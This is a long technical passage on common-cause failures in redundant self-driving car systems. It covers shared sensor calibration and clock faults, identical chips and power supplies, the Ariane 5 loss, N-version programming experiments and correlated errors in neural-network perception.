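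Werling and colleagues recommend keeping even a weak influence in the network if it acts on several channels, because it can affect the overall risk. Analysts who study each sensor separately tend to discard such factors as minor. A shared cause can also affect more than perception. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop, so a model that treats the two separately will underestimate the risk.

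### Faults that leave each sensor looking healthy

Sensor fusion works well when one sensor is obviously worse than the others. For example, low sun may blind a camera while the radar still measures distance, and the software can then give the camera less weight. Possenti and colleagues argue that fusion algorithms often assume that sensors degrade independently and that their measurements are consistent. Calibration and software faults can break these assumptions.

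Calibration gives the software each sensor's position and orientation. If a knock turns the lidar by one degree, the point cloud remains sharp, but a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side. Giving less weight to noisy data doesn't help because the misalignment adds no noise. A shock or a repair can cause such an error suddenly, while vibration and ageing cause it gradually. Possenti and colleagues consider gradual drift particularly insidious because the car keeps operating while its sensors' measurements diverge.

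Timing errors have a similar effect. Possenti and colleagues class them as software faults because they arise from delays or incorrect time stamps in the sensor's firmware. Their fault-injection toolkit can delay camera and lidar frames by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second appears two metres behind her true position. The toolkit can also simulate a camera that keeps repeating its last good frame, which would probably pass a test of image quality.

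Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing different sensors to find calibration errors, and checking time stamps and frame order to find software faults. In the example car, a misaligned lidar would make the two channels give different positions for the pedestrian. The mismatch is a useful warning, but the selector still can't determine which channel is right.

Comparing sensors cannot reveal an error that they all share. If a technician aligns the cameras, lidar and radar using one target, and the target is a degree off centre, all the sensors will be wrong by the same angle and their measurements will still agree. Similarly, if a shared clock stamps every measurement 0.2 seconds too late, the data appear more recent than they are, and a car travelling at 50 km/h is almost three metres closer to a parked lorry than both channels calculate. Detecting either error requires a reference outside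 the shared process, such as a second target or a separate clock.

Possenti and colleagues reason from the types of fault and don't measure how often fusion fails. Their toolkit contains 94 fault routines, but it processes the camera, lidar and radar streams separately, so a tester has to schedule matching faults in several streams to simulate a common cause. The severity levels aren't calibrated against real damaged sensors. The toolkit can therefore help to find faults that a car's monitors don't detect, but it can't supply the probabilities for a Bayesian network.

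### The completed list

An analyst who stops at the hardware diagram will probably find the power connection and the selector, but not the workshop target, the wheel diameter or the gap in the specification. Another mistake is to treat a row as closed once it contains a measure, without asking how often the measure works. The list also goes out of date. A software update can add the same library to both channels, and a change of supplier can put the same component in both, so the analyst should reopen the analysis after each such change.

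For the example car, a first version might look like this:

| Shared cause | Channels affected | How it would show | Measure | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong wheel diameter | A and B | Both brake too late | Compare wheel speed with speed estimates from each channel's sensors | Small errors may not trigger an alarm |
| Late clock | A and B | Both place objects where they were a moment ago | Check against a separate clock | How many clock faults the check catches |
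| Misplaced workshop target | A and B | All sensors are off by the same angle and agree | Repeat the alignment with a second target | The same technician may repeat the mistake |
| Stationary object | B, and A to a lesser extent | No detection and no fault code | Track tests with many stationary objects | Objects that nobody thought to test |
| Selector fault | A and B | The healthy channel never gets control | Verify the switching logic and let B brake directly | False braking by B |
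| Power connection | A and B | Both computers restart | Separate supplies | A common earth or connector |
| Common chip or library | A and B | Both crash or make the same error | Different chips and libraries | Common code deeper in the system |
| Similar training drives | A and B | Both overlook the same rare road user | Separate data, and joint tests on rare cases | Cases missing from the tests as well |
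| Outdated map | A and B | Both follow the old lane | Compare the map with live lane detection | Faded or contradictory markings |
| Fog | A and B | Both detect objects later | Slow down or stop in poor visibility | Fog too thin for the car to recognise |
| Gap in the specification | A and B | Neither responds to the hazard | Review incidents from other fleets | Hazards that no fleet has reported |
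| Loss of remote assistance | A and B | The car waits for an answer | A safe stop that needs no outside help | Whether the stopping place is safe |

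## Shared chips, operating systems, toolchains, suppliers and power

The example car's list of shared causes has one row for a common chip or library and another for the power connection. Each row covers many items, including compilers in the first and earth bolts in the second.

### What a second computer catches

A duplicate computer protects well against random hardware faults, such as a worn-out part, a flaw in one particular chip, or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. These faults affect one part at one moment, so an identical copy will almost certainly keep working.

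Many safety controllers use the same idea inside a single chip. In lockstep, two processor cores execute the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs. If a flipped bit turns a 3 into a 7 in one core, the outputs differ and the circuit signals an error. The comparison doesn't show which core is right, so a lockstep pair normally shuts down. This stops a wrong command from reaching the brakes, but something else then has to drive the car.

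*Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* (Schorn, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which one computer drives and a second stands by. Each must stop its output when its diagnostics find a fault. A standby computer that runs all the time wears out along with the first, while one that stays off needs time to start, and at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres every second. Waymo keeps its secondary computer running. Most such systems also exchange short "I am alive" messages. These stop when a computer crashes but continue when it calculates the wrong stopping distance, so they don't reveal that error.

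A comparison between copies only works if the fault makes them differ:

| Fault | Two cores in lockstep | A second, identical computer | A second computer of another design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particle flips a bit | Detect it and stop | Takes over | Takes over |
| One computer loses power | Stop | Takes over, if its own supply works | Takes over, if its own supply works |
| The chip design contains an error | Agree on the wrong result | Repeats the error | Probably avoids it |
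| The program contains a bug | Agree on the wrong result | Repeats the bug | Repeats it if the program is the same |
| The wheel speed is wrong | Agree on the wrong result | Repeats the error | Repeats it unless it has another source |
| An update is faulty | Agree on the wrong result | Repeats the error if it has the same update | Avoids it only if its update is different |

### Ariane 5 flight 501

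The European launcher Ariane 5 made its maiden flight on 4 June 1996 with two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement. According to the official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), the two systems had the same hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby, and the main computer would switch over if the active unit failed.

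The design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of its software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 5 this alignment code served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because Ariane 4 had needed a quick way to restart an interrupted countdown. The code converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value stayed safely below that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

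The backup unit stopped first. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit stopped on the same conversion, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit also sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and about two seconds later the rocket began to break up.

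Both units were physically healthy. Their specification required the processor to shut down after any software exception, so a third identical unit would have stopped as well. That rule makes sense for a random fault, because the other unit can be expected to work. Lions and colleagues trace it to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". They recommended that such sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

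The engineers identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, because the processor had a workload limit of 80% and they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. Nobody checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. Simulations of the complete flight used a software model instead of the real units. Lions and colleagues conclude that including the units could have revealed the failure.

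Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputes that poor software engineering caused the loss and attributes it to a failure of system engineering. On either account, Ariane 4's successful flights were weak evidence for Ariane 5. A car developer relies on similar evidence when it reuses a computer because the computer has driven millions of kilometres in an earlier model.

### Down the stack

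The two units on Ariane 5 shared both a defect and the event that triggered it, because they were on the same rocket. The example car is less exposed because its channels process different sensor data. Even if both use the same faulty library, they may not reach the faulty part at the same time. Suppose the defect makes each channel fail once in 1,000 hours, at unrelated moments, and channel B needs ten seconds to stop the car after channel A fails. B will then fail during about one in 360,000 of these stops.

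A common trigger removes this protection. Suppose that both operating systems count the milliseconds since they started in a 32-bit number, which runs out after 49.7 days. If both computers start together and the software mishandles the overflow, they fail together. Restarting them on different days would prevent this at almost no cost. The same search for defects and triggers applies to every layer between the chip and the driving program:

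| Layer | How one defect can reach both channels | What separation costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Every chip of the model contains the same design error. Makers publish known ones as errata, but some remain undiscovered | A second board design, and moving one channel's software to another chip |
| Firmware, which starts the chip and sets its memory and voltages | A wrong setting prevents both computers from restarting after a voltage dip | A second set of firmware to test and keep secure |
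| Hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share a chip | A scheduling error leaves both driving programs short of computing time | A second product to qualify, or a simpler chip that needs no hypervisor |
| Operating system | A counter overflows in both after the same running time | A second safety-certified system and engineers who know it |
| Drivers, which connect the operating system to devices | The camera and lidar drivers differ, but both computers hang on the same network driver | Different network hardware, or a second driver to maintain |
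| Compiler, which translates source code for the chip | It mistranslates a correct calculation in both programs | A second compiler is fairly cheap, but engineers must repeat the tests for it |
| Neural-network runtime, which executes trained networks on the chip | A faulty operation distorts both perception networks | Converting and testing one network with another runtime |
| Middleware, which carries messages between programs | One malformed message crashes both receivers | A second message system, and a gateway that both channels may then share |
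| Clock | Both channels attach the wrong time to their measurements | A second time source and a way to compare the two |
| Update server | Both channels install the same bad release on the same night | Updating them days apart, so that each must work with the other's old and new versions |

The neural-network runtime performs conversions much like the one that stopped Ariane 5. It fits a network's numbers into small formats so that the chip can process more of them at once. NVIDIA quotes the speed of Thor, its chip for automated driving, for 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, and for a 4-bit format. A runtime typically replaces a number that is too large with the largest one allowed and continues. If the scaling is wrong, a strong detection of a pedestrian can come out weak without any error message. Two networks from different teams can both have this error if they use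 the same faulty operation. Engineers can look for such errors by running the same recordings through the network at full precision and comparing the results.

Separating every layer would amount to developing a second product. Schorn describes a cheaper design combining a self-monitoring main system with a limp-home system, each with its own power, clock and reset. The limp-home system only has to bring the car to a safe state, so it can use a smaller chip of a different design and much less software. The two systems still need to communicate to some extent. Schorn points out that in systems with three voting computers, the coordination that keeps their data consistent adds dependencies.

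### Two computers of one design

Carmakers can use NVIDIA's Hyperion platform to build cars up to Level 4. NVIDIA describes it as two Thor chips on a single board, running the DriveOS operating system, and says this provides the performance and redundancy that Level 4 requires. The previous generation, for cars up to Level 3, has two Orin chips. In both generations, the two main chips are identical.

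According to NVIDIA's feature list for DriveOS 7, two Thor chips can exchange data directly, and the system can send the same camera image to several chips at once. The main chip and a separate microcontroller can use the same bus to reach temperature and voltage monitors. Sending images to both Thor chips should help the second take over quickly, because it already has the same images. But a malformed image can also reach both chips, and a jammed bus could cut off both the main chip and the microcontroller from the monitors.

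NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report* claims "diversity and redundancy" in computing hardware, sensors and software. The claim is fair for the sensors and partly fair for the software. NVIDIA's safety system, Halos, combines a conventional modular driving stack with an end-to-end network, and its design includes a fallback plan. The two stacks may interpret a cyclist differently, which could help the car detect a mistake. However, if both stacks run on NVIDIA's Thor chip and DriveOS operating system, a defect in the chip or the operating system can still stop both.

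Waymo uses a wider mixture of parts. It pairs its own machine-learning chip with purchased processors and accelerators, according to The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list*. This mixture protects against a design error only if one kind of chip can take over from another. If each half of Waymo's computer contains the same mixture, a design error in the custom chip will be present in both halves.

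Schorn describes an automotive case study that used different chip designs in its two channels to reduce common-cause failures. One channel used an Infineon Aurix safety controller, and the other used two ARM microcontrollers with lockstep in software. Doing the same with chips that run large perception networks would probably cost far more than it does with these small controllers, so it is more realistic to use a different supplier for a simple limp-home computer.

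Some of the shared parts come from suppliers that serve much of the industry. NVIDIA (2025) named Mercedes-Benz, JLR and Volvo Cars as adopters of Hyperion. Counterpoint Research, an analyst firm, describes NVIDIA as moving from one-off arrangements to a standardized platform for more carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators. This is evidence that the platform is spreading, but it doesn't establish a market share. A carmaker could therefore buy channel A from one company and channel B from another and still get the same chip and operating system in both.

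The dependence can extend to testing. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes NVIDIA's computing platform, operating system, driving model and simulation-based evaluation framework, as well as its laboratory, which inspects partners' work and issues certificates. If the driving model and the simulator are built on the same wrong assumption about how headlights dazzle a camera, the car can pass the test and fail on the road. NVIDIA also reports safety assessments by the outside inspection bodies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. These are a useful safeguard, especially where the assessors use their own test data.

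A common supplier also has advantages, because many customers test the same part, and when one finds a defect, it can be corrected for all of them. However, an undiscovered defect sits in many fleets. For the example car, the main concern is whether anyone can trace the common code. Schmid interviewed nine people from a carmaker, a supplier and service companies about common-failure analysis, and suppliers were among the parties they named repeatedly. A carmaker without access to an operating system's source code depends on the supplier to find out what the two channels share inside it.

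### Power, heat and position

According to Schmid, the fault that makes a backup necessary must not also disable it. A shared power supply can easily break this rule. Suppose the main and backup computers share a 12-volt battery and cable with a combined resistance of 0.02 ohms. A short circuit elsewhere in the car that draws 300 amps would lower the voltage to 6 volts until a fuse blows, and both computers might restart. A second battery helps if a switch isolates it quickly enough. But corrosion can still disconnect both computers if they share an earth bolt or a power connector. Waymo provides independent power sources for each critical driving system, which removes the most obvious shared part.

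Cooling creates a similar dependence. Waymo connects its computer to the vehicle's liquid cooling system so that the computer can run at full performance in the heat of Phoenix. If one loop cools both computers in a car, both will heat up when the pump fails or the loop leaks. Hot chips usually slow down before they shut off, so the first symptom may be late braking commands from both computers.

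Two chips on one board can also fail together if water gets in, a nearby part catches fire or another car hits that corner of the vehicle. Placing the computers at opposite ends of the car reduces this risk but requires longer cables and another enclosure to seal and cool.

### Questions for the developer

An assessor should ask for documents and test records, because a short spoken answer can conceal a lot of shared equipment.

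- **Which products and versions does each channel use, from the chip to the update server?** The answer should be two complete lists. "They run on separate computers" is worrying because the computers may be identical.
- **What could trigger a shared defect in both channels before the car has stopped?** "We have never seen that happen" says little about a counter that overflows after 49.7 days if the longest test lasted a month.
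- **Which known chip errata affect both channels, and how does the software avoid them?** The developer should worry the assessor if it has left this entirely to the supplier, or if its list covers an older revision of the chip.
- **What does a computer do after a software exception?** "It shuts down and the other one takes over" was the rule on Ariane 5. The developer needs to show why the same exception won't stop the other computer.
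- **Did the tests of the whole car use the real computers with the final software?** "The supplier has already qualified them" was one of the reasons for leaving the real units out of Ariane 5's simulations.
- **How long does the switch take in the worst case, and can the remaining computer carry the load?** An average switching time is not enough, nor is a test with an empty road and little to process.
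- **What happened when engineers shorted one supply, disconnected one earth cable and stopped the coolant pump?** A circuit diagram with two power supplies is a poor substitute for this test.
- **Who built the tools that produced the safety evidence?** If one company supplied the driving model, the simulator and the certificate, the assessor should ask for at least one test that someone else designed.

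## Whether separately written software fails independently

A second computer doesn't help if it runs the same faulty program as the first, so the example car uses separately written software in each channel. Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied how much this helps, mostly under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same function from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions process the same inputs, and a voter passes on the output that most agree on.

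*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses of multi-version programming. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for traffic control around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when they disagreed. A car at motorway speed has no equally simple way to respond when its programs disagree.

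Some advocates also hoped to save on testing, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. The main drawback was that N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with generated versions, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

A software bug normally produces the same failure whenever the same input arrives. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that software still has a failure probability because it is uncertain which inputs will arrive. A program's failure set is all the inputs it gets wrong, and its failure probability is the chance that the next input belongs to that set. Two versions fail together when an input belongs to both of their failure sets. Multiplying their failure probabilities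 to estimate the chance that both fail therefore assumes that the sets overlap no more than they would by chance.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The specification had already been used in an earlier experiment, which had exposed its ambiguities. After the students had done their own testing, each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set so that these tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

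The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference or crash counted as a failure. The inputs represented unusual events. If one occurs every ten minutes, a million correspond to about 20 years of operation.

The programs were good. Six never failed, the average one failed on about seven in 10,000 inputs, and the worst failed on about one in 100. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

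The amount of dependence varied enormously between pairs. Each of these pairs has one version from each university:

| Versions | Failures of each | Joint failures expected by chance | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |

Version 20 failed every time version 8 did, so it would have been worthless as version 8's backup. Versions 6 and 22 were close to independent. Averaged over all the pairs, the second version also failed in about one in 54 of the first version's failures. That is a large improvement over a single version, but multiplying the failure rates, as if the versions failed independently, would have predicted an improvement about 36 times larger.

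Some mistakes were individual slips. One programmer typed the wrong index in a function call, which made the program fail 1,297 times. The shared mistakes were harder to spot. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but small angles have almost identical cosines (1 for 0° and 0.99985 for 1°), so limited precision can hide the difference.

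Another shared mistake involved three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two are either in the same direction, 0 degrees apart, or in opposite directions, 180 degrees apart. More than one programmer forgot the second case. One of their versions failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson don't think the specification caused these shared faults. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. This fits the students' answers, which named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult.

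### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment. They called the development process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also reported that identical faults were rare in their own six-version experiment.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs were at least as good as their critics'. The programs in one UCLA study had an average failure rate of 27%, compared with 0.07% for Knight and Leveson's, although the UCLA study may have used deliberately difficult inputs. Counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can cause programs to fail on the same inputs. Many of the faults that produced joint failures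 in the 27 programs looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the code.

The critics had a better point about voting. If two of three versions fail but give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority, so no wrong command gets through. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that produces no output has still failed. The distinction matters somewhat for a car, because three different steering commands reveal a fault that a unanimous wrong command would not. But the car still needs a safe command within a fraction of a second.

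The strongest reply to the critics came from a second experiment, NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one UCLA recommended. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, this experiment also showed that the programs did not fail independently.

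Neither experiment settles how dependent failures are in industrial software. Most of the 27 programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and the programs were only a few hundred lines long. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the program they tested and say that the method may still work. Airbus flight controls have apparently had no critical failure where they use diverse software, which supports using diversity but doesn't show that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

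### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how versions can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Imagine everyone who could have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, is the average version's failure probability:

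p = E[θ]

Now pick two programmers at random. On a given input x, each one's version fails with probability θ(x). Since the programmers worked separately, both versions fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The last step holds because variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Variance can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as they would if they failed independently. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which is hardly plausible for a real program. The error correlation is ρ = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)).

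Three cases with the same average show how much the variation matters. In each, a version fails once in 10,000 encounters:

| Difficult encounters | Share of versions that fail in them | Both versions fail, per 100 million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, equally | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 | 5,000 |

In the second case, the average of θ² is 1/100 × (1/100)², or one in a million. The correlation is then about 0.01, so one difficult encounter in 100 is enough to produce the low value used earlier to show the limits of multiplication. Versions from a single language model might come closer to the third case if the model tends to repeat the same mistake in each version. Neural networks show the same pattern of shared difficulty.

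Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they worked with invented distributions. In one, no input makes more than 10% of versions fail, and the average version fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. When the variation in difficulty is included, reaching that level takes 17 versions.

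Adding versions can also make the result worse, because voting helps only on inputs that most programmers handle correctly. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a majority vote among three versions will be wrong on that input 65% of the time, and a vote among more versions will be wrong even more often.

The formula gives the average over all the pairs of versions a project could have produced. An assessor has to judge one particular pair, which can be far better or far worse than the average, as with the pair of versions 6 and 22 and the pair of versions 8 and 20.

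### Making the difficulties differ

If the teams use different methods, they may find different inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability that both versions fail becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

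The variance has become a covariance, which can be negative. If inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions will fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion with a similar model in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, and describes the result as theoretically possible.

Suppose that 1 in 100 encounters is difficult for channel A's software, which then fails once in 100 such encounters, and that the same rates apply to channel B. The number of double failures depends on how many of the difficult encounters are the same:

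| Share of A's difficult encounters that are also difficult for B | Both fail, per 100 million encounters |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Changing the method can greatly reduce double failures but still leave them far more common than they would be if the failures were independent. The double-failure rate equals the product of the two separate failure rates only if the overlap falls to one in 100, the level expected by chance.

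The straight-line mistake shows which differences are likely to help. A team required to check whether the three points form a triangle with zero area couldn't have forgotten the 180-degree case, because the area is zero whether the other two points lie in the same direction or in opposite ones. Rounding might have caused errors in very small triangles, but those would probably have affected different inputs. Writing the angle calculation in another programming language would hardly have helped, because the mistake was in the geometry.

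UCLA's six-version experiment used six programming languages, but its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, partly so that a voter could compare intermediate results. Knight and Leveson considered the resulting programs practically identical in design. Requiring each version to expose more intermediate results for comparison leaves its programmers less freedom to use a different method.

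### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Miller's formula requires a covariance that is hard to measure for two reliable programs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids the need for this covariance in one design, where channel A is complex and channel B is very simple. The paper assumes that A will sometimes fail. B may be simple enough to be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates.

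The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

Let p_A be the probability that A fails when needed, and q_B the probability that B is imperfect. Then

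P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × q_B

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails, so A and B can fail together only if B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The multiplication is valid because B's perfection doesn't depend on the situation. A difficult encounter makes A more likely to fail, and B too if B is imperfect, but it can't make a perfect program imperfect.

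If A fails once in 1,000 demands and assessors put the chance that B contains any critical fault at 1 in 100, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Evidence for the first number can come from testing under realistic conditions. The second needs different evidence, such as a mathematical proof that B meets its specification, and a single failure of B in testing would disprove the claim that it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in estimating such probabilities.

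The assessors may also be wrong about something that affects both channels, such as the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability C for this and suggest 1 in 100,000, which doubles the total in the example to 2 in 100,000. If better evidence reduced both p_A and q_B to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000 because of C.

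In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues have since extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel. For a car, though, the difficulty is finding a channel that is even close to perfect.

### From reactors to cars

A program that begins a stop when the main computer's messages cease, or a limiter on steering force, might be simple enough for a claim of perfection, but a pedestrian detector isn't. The claim also has to cover the whole channel, including its sensors. Engineers could prove that a small program always brakes when the lidar reports an obstacle, but the channel still fails if fog hides the obstacle from the lidar. If q_B is close to 1, the bound is close to p_A and gives almost no credit for the second channel, even if that channel is useful in practice. Doer/checker designs face this limit when the checker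 has to perceive the road for itself.

For most driving software, different methods are therefore the more realistic goal. If two teams both predict a cyclist's path by assuming that she will keep her speed, both predictions will be wrong when she brakes suddenly. If one team's program instead calculates every position she could reach within the next two seconds, it will tend to go wrong in other situations, for example by stopping unnecessarily when a cyclist waits at a side road. A manufacturer that hires a second team without asking for a different method may get the same one.

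The logic that connects the channels needs the same scrutiny as the channels themselves. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged "healthiest" controlled the pumps. It calculated the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The example car's selector could make the same kind of error by selecting channel A because A's self-tests pass, even though A's brake commands never arrive.

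Programs that use very different methods still fail together if they implement the same mistaken requirement. Suppose the specification requires both programs to ignore anything lower than 30 centimetres, so that the car doesn't brake for litter. A person lying in the road may be lower than that. Both programs can then be free of coding errors, produce matching outputs, and fail to brake for that person. A formal proof doesn't help if it shows only that a program follows this specification.

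Separate specifications offer some protection. Knight and Leveson mention a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues in which engineers mathematically compared two independent specifications before anyone wrote the programs, so that they could find and correct contradictions. Knight and Leveson are less impressed by a UCLA experiment with three specifications in three different languages, because one person wrote all three. For the example car, the second author should preferably start from the hazards and accident records, without seeing the first specification. Even then, the comparison finds only differences, so it will miss a hazard that neither author considered, such as a person lying in the road.

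## Correlated errors in machine-learned perception

A team that programs a pedestrian detector by hand has to decide what a pedestrian looks like, whereas a team that trains a neural network leaves most of this decision to training examples. It collects recordings, pays people to mark the pedestrians in them, and runs a training program that adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the marks. The training examples then serve largely as the specification, and like a written specification, they can leave out a hazard. Even if the example car's two channels have different programmers, code and computers, both can overlook a person lying in the road because hardly anyone in the recordings is lying down.

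### Why detectors miss the same objects

Rare objects can be missing from two teams' training data even if the teams never exchange data. Suppose that a horse-drawn cart appears on average once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that each team trains its detector on 5,000 hours. Each team then has a 61% chance of recording no cart at all. If both teams use the same recordings, the chance that neither detector trains on a cart is also 61%. Separate recordings, which require twice as much driving, reduce that chance only to 37%.

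A network can also learn the wrong cue from plentiful examples. If most of the pedestrians in its training data are on zebra crossings, it may treat the stripes as evidence of a pedestrian and then miss someone on a motorway. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) calls such a cue a shortcut and suggests that different models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. Its evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version with altered textures, shared far fewer errors than two very different networks both trained on ImageNet.

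Networks trained on the same labels learn the same labelling mistakes. Suppose annotators must skip anyone who is more than 80% hidden. If a network detects a child whose head shows above a parked car, the training program treats this as a false alarm and adjusts the weights to prevent it. Redundant channels trained on these labels both learn to ignore the child. The usual test won't reveal the problem, because it compares the output with labels made under the same rule. Labelling software can have the same effect if it proposes boxes that annotators accept without much thought.

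Many teams also start from the same pretrained backbone, the part of a perception network that turns raw images into features, and then fine-tune it on their own recordings. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists a common foundation model as one way errors can become correlated, and notes that providers often train their own networks on the same public image collections.

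*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows that sharing a backbone can make two detectors more likely to miss the same object. Let q be the probability that a detector fine-tuned from a given backbone misses a certain object. If two detectors start from the same backbone and the fine-tuning is otherwise independent, both miss the object with probability E[q²], averaged over the backbones the teams might have chosen. With separately trained backbones, the probability is (E[q])², which is never larger. The mathematics is the same as for inputs that vary in difficulty, except that here the backbones vary.

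Two detectors can be far more likely to miss the same object if they share a backbone. Suppose one backbone in 100 has a blind spot for mobility scooters, so that detectors built on it miss half of them, while detectors built on any other backbone miss one in 1,000. On average, both detectors miss a given scooter about once in 28,000 encounters if they have separate backbones, and about once in 400 if they share one. Repeating the fine-tuning generally doesn't repair such a blind spot.

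Similar training objectives also make errors more correlated. Training normally minimises the average error, so common objects dominate, and two networks trained this way tend to neglect the same rare ones. Even substantially different objectives may not help. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) compared networks that learn from labels with networks that learn their features from unlabelled images. Errors coincided as often between the two groups as within each group.

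Some inputs would defeat almost any detector. A pedestrian in a dark coat 80 metres away may cover only a few pixels and reflect two or three laser pulses. Better training can help a detector use that information more fully, but it can't supply information the sensors didn't record.

### Experiments with letters, photographs and digits

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how much of this dependence engineers can remove. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters from EMNIST and ten kinds of object in the tiny colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair had the same or separate training images, the same design or designs that differed by one layer, and the same or different methods for setting their starting weights. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

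| Images | Training images | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 91% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 90% | 6.4% |
| Photographs | Same | 0.73 to 0.74 | 72% | 22% |
| Photographs | Separate | 0.65 to 0.66 | 66% | 26% |

Changing the networks' design or starting weights barely affected the correlation, while training them on separate images reduced it noticeably. The last column, derived from the correlation formula, shows that the networks trained on separate images still failed together about as often on letters, and more often on photographs, because each made more errors. Gottschalk and colleagues report giving every network half of the training images to keep the comparison fair, and they don't explain the loss of accuracy. An assessor told that a developer has reduced the correlation should ask whether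 double failures have also become rarer.

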